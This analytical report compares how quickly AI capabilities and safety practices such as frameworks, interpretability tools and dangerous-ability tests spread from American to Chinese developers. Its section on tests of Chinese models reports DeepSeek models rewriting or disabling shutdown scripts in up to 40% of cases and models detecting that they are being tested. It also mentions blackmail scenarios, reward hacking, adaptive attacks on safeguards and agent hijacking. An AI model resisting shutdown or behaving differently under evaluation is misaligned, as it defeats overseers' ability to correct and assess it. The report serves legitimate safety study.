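The table below counts calendar months from the first well-known American use to a documented use in China. In the table, a safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that early American frameworks included tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, a schedule for running them, and conditions for halting development or release. A sparse autoencoder helps researchers interpret a neural network by separating its internal activity into features that a person can often recognise, such as a topic or a style of writing.

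| Method or ability | American use | Chinese use that counts as adoption | Lag in months | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: training a model to reason at length before answering | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | 4 | The model's answers, but not the training method |
| Capability: general ability of GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro matches it, April 2026 | 8 | The model's answers |
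| Capability: general ability of GPT-5.2 | OpenAI, December 2025 | Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matches it, June 2026 | 6 | The model's answers |
| Capability: hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, February 2026 | GLM-5.2 matches it, June 2026 | 4 | The model's answers |
| Safety: sparse autoencoders for language models | Anthropic, October 2023 | Fudan University publishes Llama Scope, October 2024 | 12 | A detailed paper |
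| Safety: testing whether a model resorts to blackmail | Anthropic, June 2025 | Fangcun AI publishes results, October 2026 | 16 | A paper and code |
| Safety: safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes one, July 2025 | 22 | The whole policy |
| Safety: safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | DeepSeek publishes a summary of one, December 2026 | 39 | The whole policy |
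| Safety: published tests for dangerous abilities | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes results, July 2025 | 28 | Descriptions and results, but not every question |
| Safety: published tests for dangerous abilities | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek commissions an outside test, published November 2026 | 44 | Descriptions and results, but not every question |

None of these methods needed in-person contact to spread. The safety methods were all public, at least in outline. OpenAI kept the training method behind o1 secret, and DeepSeek worked out its own. The lags for safety methods are upper limits, since Chinese developers may have used the methods earlier without it being noticed.

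The figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's model-testing body. CAISI (2026) assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and calculates the chance of a correct answer as σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty are the same. It fits these values to all the results, then converts ability to a points scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

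On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. But DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which describes this as broadly consistent with other estimates of about seven months. CAISI's estimate of eight months seems the most reliable of these figures for V4 Pro, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those.

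### Choosing different pairs

The median safety lag is 19 months if each method counts as adopted when the first Chinese group in the table used it. The median capability lag is five months. The comparison is uneven because the capability entries are all commercial models, while the early users of safety methods were a university, a state-backed laboratory and an independent testing group. DeepSeek's own safety lags are 39 and 44 months, but other Chinese companies may have moved sooner, so its figures don't describe the whole industry.

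Pairs that make the safety lag look short are also easy to find. The lag for sparse autoencoders is 12 months if Llama Scope marks their arrival, but only four if the starting point is a Fudan group's use of them in February 2024 on a small model that plays the board game Othello. Anthropic's 2023 paper also used a tiny network. Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model in May 2024, and Llama Scope followed five months later with 256 autoencoders for an eight-billion-parameter model.

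The lag varies even more for staged release, in which a developer makes a model available in steps. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The lag is five months if counted from April, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, but more than seven years if counted from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse.

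The result depends on which examples are compared. Using the Othello paper and the Mythos comparison for safety, and DeepSeek V4 Pro for capabilities, would suggest that safety methods reach China faster than capabilities. Counting the preview of R1 that DeepSeek put online in November 2024 would also shorten the reasoning lag from four months to two. The claim that safety takes longer is well supported for companies' policies and testing practices, but there is little sign of any difference for research tools such as sparse autoencoders.

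Part of the safety lag is harmless. A company with weak models has little need for a policy on dangerous ones, so a country whose models are eight months behind might reasonably adopt frameworks eight months later. That would still leave 14 months of the 22-month lag before the Shanghai framework unexplained.

### From Anthropic to Shanghai to DeepSeek

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its framework with Concordia AI at the time of the World AI Conference in July 2025, along with the results of its own tests. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the tests as building on global best practices. They covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-copying. The laboratory set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no developer should cross. It found that some models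 had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results were similar to Anthropic's. This suggests that the laboratory had learned to run the tests properly, mostly without the visits on which the British laser builders depended. But Clark's remark was general and doesn't establish that the two organisations would get similar results on each test.

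Chinese companies were slower. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, but AI Frontiers reported after the Shanghai conference that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its commitments. Compliance was also patchy among signatories from other countries. DeepSeek did not join a second round of domestic safety commitments that summer.

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) explains the policy. DeepSeek tests for hacking, chemical and biological misuse, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, and compares the new model with other companies' models in each area. A model weaker than the best open one goes into the lowest tier, and DeepSeek can release it once it passes the relevant safety tests. A model that equals or beats the best open one needs further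 analysis and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people before anyone can download it. Models that equal the best closed ones go into the top tier, and DeepSeek will release their weights only if test results are sufficiently far below its red lines.

Filters on DeepSeek's servers don't accompany a downloaded model, a problem that companies with closed models don't have. The policy sensibly addresses this by having DeepSeek test every model without the filters before releasing it openly. The tiers are more questionable because they shift whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. A model that could help someone build a weapon would drop to the lowest tier if another company had already released a slightly better one. That may be realistic about how much harm one more release would do, but if every company followed the same rule, each could use the latest release to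 justify its next one.

According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy refers to red lines in a newer version of the framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory. The idea of a safety framework therefore seems to have reached DeepSeek at least partly through other Chinese organisations. The Shanghai laboratory had a framework after 22 months, and DeepSeek had one 17 months later. American visas and Chinese exit permits can't directly explain those 17 months, because DeepSeek's staff need neither to travel to Shanghai.

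### Research papers and company practice

Concordia AI's regular surveys of Chinese safety work, the latest released in July 2026, have recorded rapid growth in research on the safety of advanced models. *The State of AI Safety in China* (spring 2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous half-year and found that 11 research groups had written a substantial portion of them. The monthly figure had risen to about 36 by June 2025 and was 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Output in a single month can be unusually high, but a near-quadrupling in two years suggests that the travel rules have not stopped the field from growing.

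Most of the research groups are at universities, and companies disclose much less. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 of them had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The count also gives equal weight to every release, including small speech transcription models that have little need for biological weapons tests. Counting only each company's most capable models would be fairer and would probably give a higher percentage.

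Chinese developers appear to be starting to do more on safety. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI to test a model and let Concordia publish unflattering results.

### Tests of Chinese models' safeguards

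Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most detailed recent test by a Chinese organisation. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no say in the findings. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested, and that the model was substantially safer than its predecessor. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to get around its safeguards. In tests of whether it would accept being shut down, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without DeepSeek's additional guardrails and in 12% with them.

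Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a smaller DeepSeek model in October without the company's money or help. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning of imminent shutdown. The rate fell to 2% when testers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. The model did better than earlier versions in blackmail scenarios.

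Both groups warned that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports the same finding by Neo Research for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Concordia AI read the test logs for signs of this and also checked whether the model had seen the questions before or had found ways to cheat. At least one Chinese organisation evidently has the practical testing skill these checks require.

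The American government has tested both the safeguards and the abilities of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model had caught up with the hacking ability of Opus 4.6 after four months. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published tricks to get around its safeguards. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. It also resisted agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI assistant, better than other open models but less well than closed American ones.

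So by June 2026 Zhipu had matched a four-month-old American model's hacking ability but not American biology safeguards. No one can measure the length of this safety lag until a Chinese model catches up. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Zhipu, because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without any filters Zhipu may use, while the American models had their companies' filters switched on. This is the right way to test what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, but it is a poorer guide to what Zhipu's engineers know about safety, since even an expert team can't attach a server filter to a file that anyone can run at home.

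In July, British and American testers at UK AISI and CAISI found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On a simulated company network, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. At the end of October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. If Moonshot did this in response to the test, it took about three months and needed only a published report.

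Concordia AI also monitors many models over time. An earlier summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, rated the risk of the GPT and Claude families as steadily low, while the risk of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose and then fell. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. Chinese companies may therefore be catching up on refusals sooner than on making models accept human control, a problem that American developers haven't solved either.

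### Safety work that moved west

There is also some evidence, though less, of Chinese safety research reaching Western users. Fudan released its Llama Scope autoencoders, and Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring networks' internals, hosts them, so Western researchers can use them on Meta's Llama model without training their own. In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on who should qualify as an outside tester of advanced models. That gave a Chinese group a small part in shaping European testing standards.

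American companies also defend themselves with Chinese models. Lawfare describes a company that ran an open model on its own machines, which kept its data private and let it respond to a hacking attack in hours instead of days. Chinese open models suit such work because they are cheap and capable. Their capability happens to serve security here, but the models could become less available if Beijing restricts their export, which it was reportedly considering.

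China has been well ahead on incident reporting. The earliest of the three Chinese regulations that RAND described took effect in March 2022. In September 2025, 42 months later, California passed a law requiring large developers to report serious safety incidents. A comparison limited to reporting rules would make the United States look like the slow adopter, although the two governments define incidents differently and California's legislators probably didn't copy China.

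### Why company safety practice took longer

Weak demand for safety frameworks best explains when companies published them. Chinese and American companies could all read Anthropic's framework on the day it appeared. OpenAI published its own after three months and Google DeepMind after eight, but Meta took 17, even though no border separated it from Anthropic and their engineers could meet in person. The Shanghai laboratory took 22 months, only five more than Meta. Many other companies were also late. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

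Later ratings also suggest that a company's priorities matter more than its country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the top three companies, all American, and a second group of three Chinese companies (Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba) and two American ones (Meta and Elon Musk's xAI). Travel limits can't explain why Meta and xAI are in the lower group. Still, the best Chinese companies rank below the best American ones.

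Chinese regulation may have directed effort elsewhere. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and constrain companies and scientists. Companies that must satisfy political censors have less time for safety tests that officials don't require. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. This fits the slow progress Concordia AI measured. The priority may be rising, since China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks in September 2026. Three months later, DeepSeek's policy covered both risks.

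Capabilities have spread faster than safety methods, even though American companies guard their training methods more closely than their safety work. One reason is that a rival can learn from a model by asking it questions, without knowing how it was trained. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher measures and may overstate this, but Anthropic's complaint about millions of automated requests makes some extraction very plausible. Open models also helped. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama after ChatGPT appeared.

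Secrecy could still delay the spread of safety work that companies and governments don't publish. CAISI keeps its biology questions and its hijacking test private. Companies rarely explain in full how they train the filters that catch dangerous requests. Singer wants the United States and China to share ways of organising tests, but not the specialist biology that testers feed into models or the testers' methods for extracting sensitive answers. A Chinese company can copy some capabilities by questioning an American model, but it can't recover this material that way. This could be one reason GLM-5.2 has weaker biology safeguards, along with Zhipu's choice to release the weights and a possible lack of interest.

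A shortage of computing power explains the capability lag better than it explains the safety lag. Lawfare reports that almost every AI researcher its contributors met in China complained of having too few advanced chips. Writing a safety policy takes no chips, and testing a model for dangers takes far fewer than training it. But a shortage can reduce safety work indirectly, because a company that has to choose between another week of training and a week of testing may choose training, especially if its customers compare models by ability. Large interpretability projects also need chips, though Fudan trained 256 autoencoders despite the shortage.

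Travel limits probably explain little of the delay in the table. The safety methods were public, and Chinese officials first warned AI researchers against visiting the United States 18 months into the 22-month gap before the Shanghai framework. Older American visa limits could have contributed, because they kept some young Chinese researchers out of the laboratories that were developing these practices. Someone who had spent a year on Anthropic's testing team might have persuaded a Chinese employer to start earlier. No dated evidence shows how often that would have happened, and Meta's case suggests that proximity often isn't enough.

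The table can't show delays in the spread of unpublished testing skills, which travel limits would affect most. Clark's remark and Concordia AI's careful checks suggest that a few Chinese groups already have these skills. It is much harder to tell from outside whether developers' own testers have them.

### Before and after the new restrictions

The data don't allow a fair comparison of lags before and after the restrictions of 2025 and 2026. CAISI measured a capability lag of about eight months in April 2026 and six in June, and Lawfare put Kimi K3 about six months behind in July. The lag did not visibly grow after reports in May that private-sector researchers needed permission to travel, but the companies had probably done most of the work on these models by then, and the figures come from different tests.

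Among safety methods, DeepSeek's policy appeared after the rules had tightened, but its 39-month lag began in 2023. There are too few newer methods to compare it with. Using them would also make safety methods seem to be spreading faster than before, because a method that first appeared in May 2026 can't yet have a lag of more than seven months.

A better comparison would give every method the same amount of time to be adopted. Researchers could list the safety techniques and capabilities that American developers introduced in 2024 and count how many a Chinese company had used within 12 months of their introduction. They could do the same for those introduced after September 2026, when China's exit regulation took effect. The second count can't be complete before the autumn of 2027.
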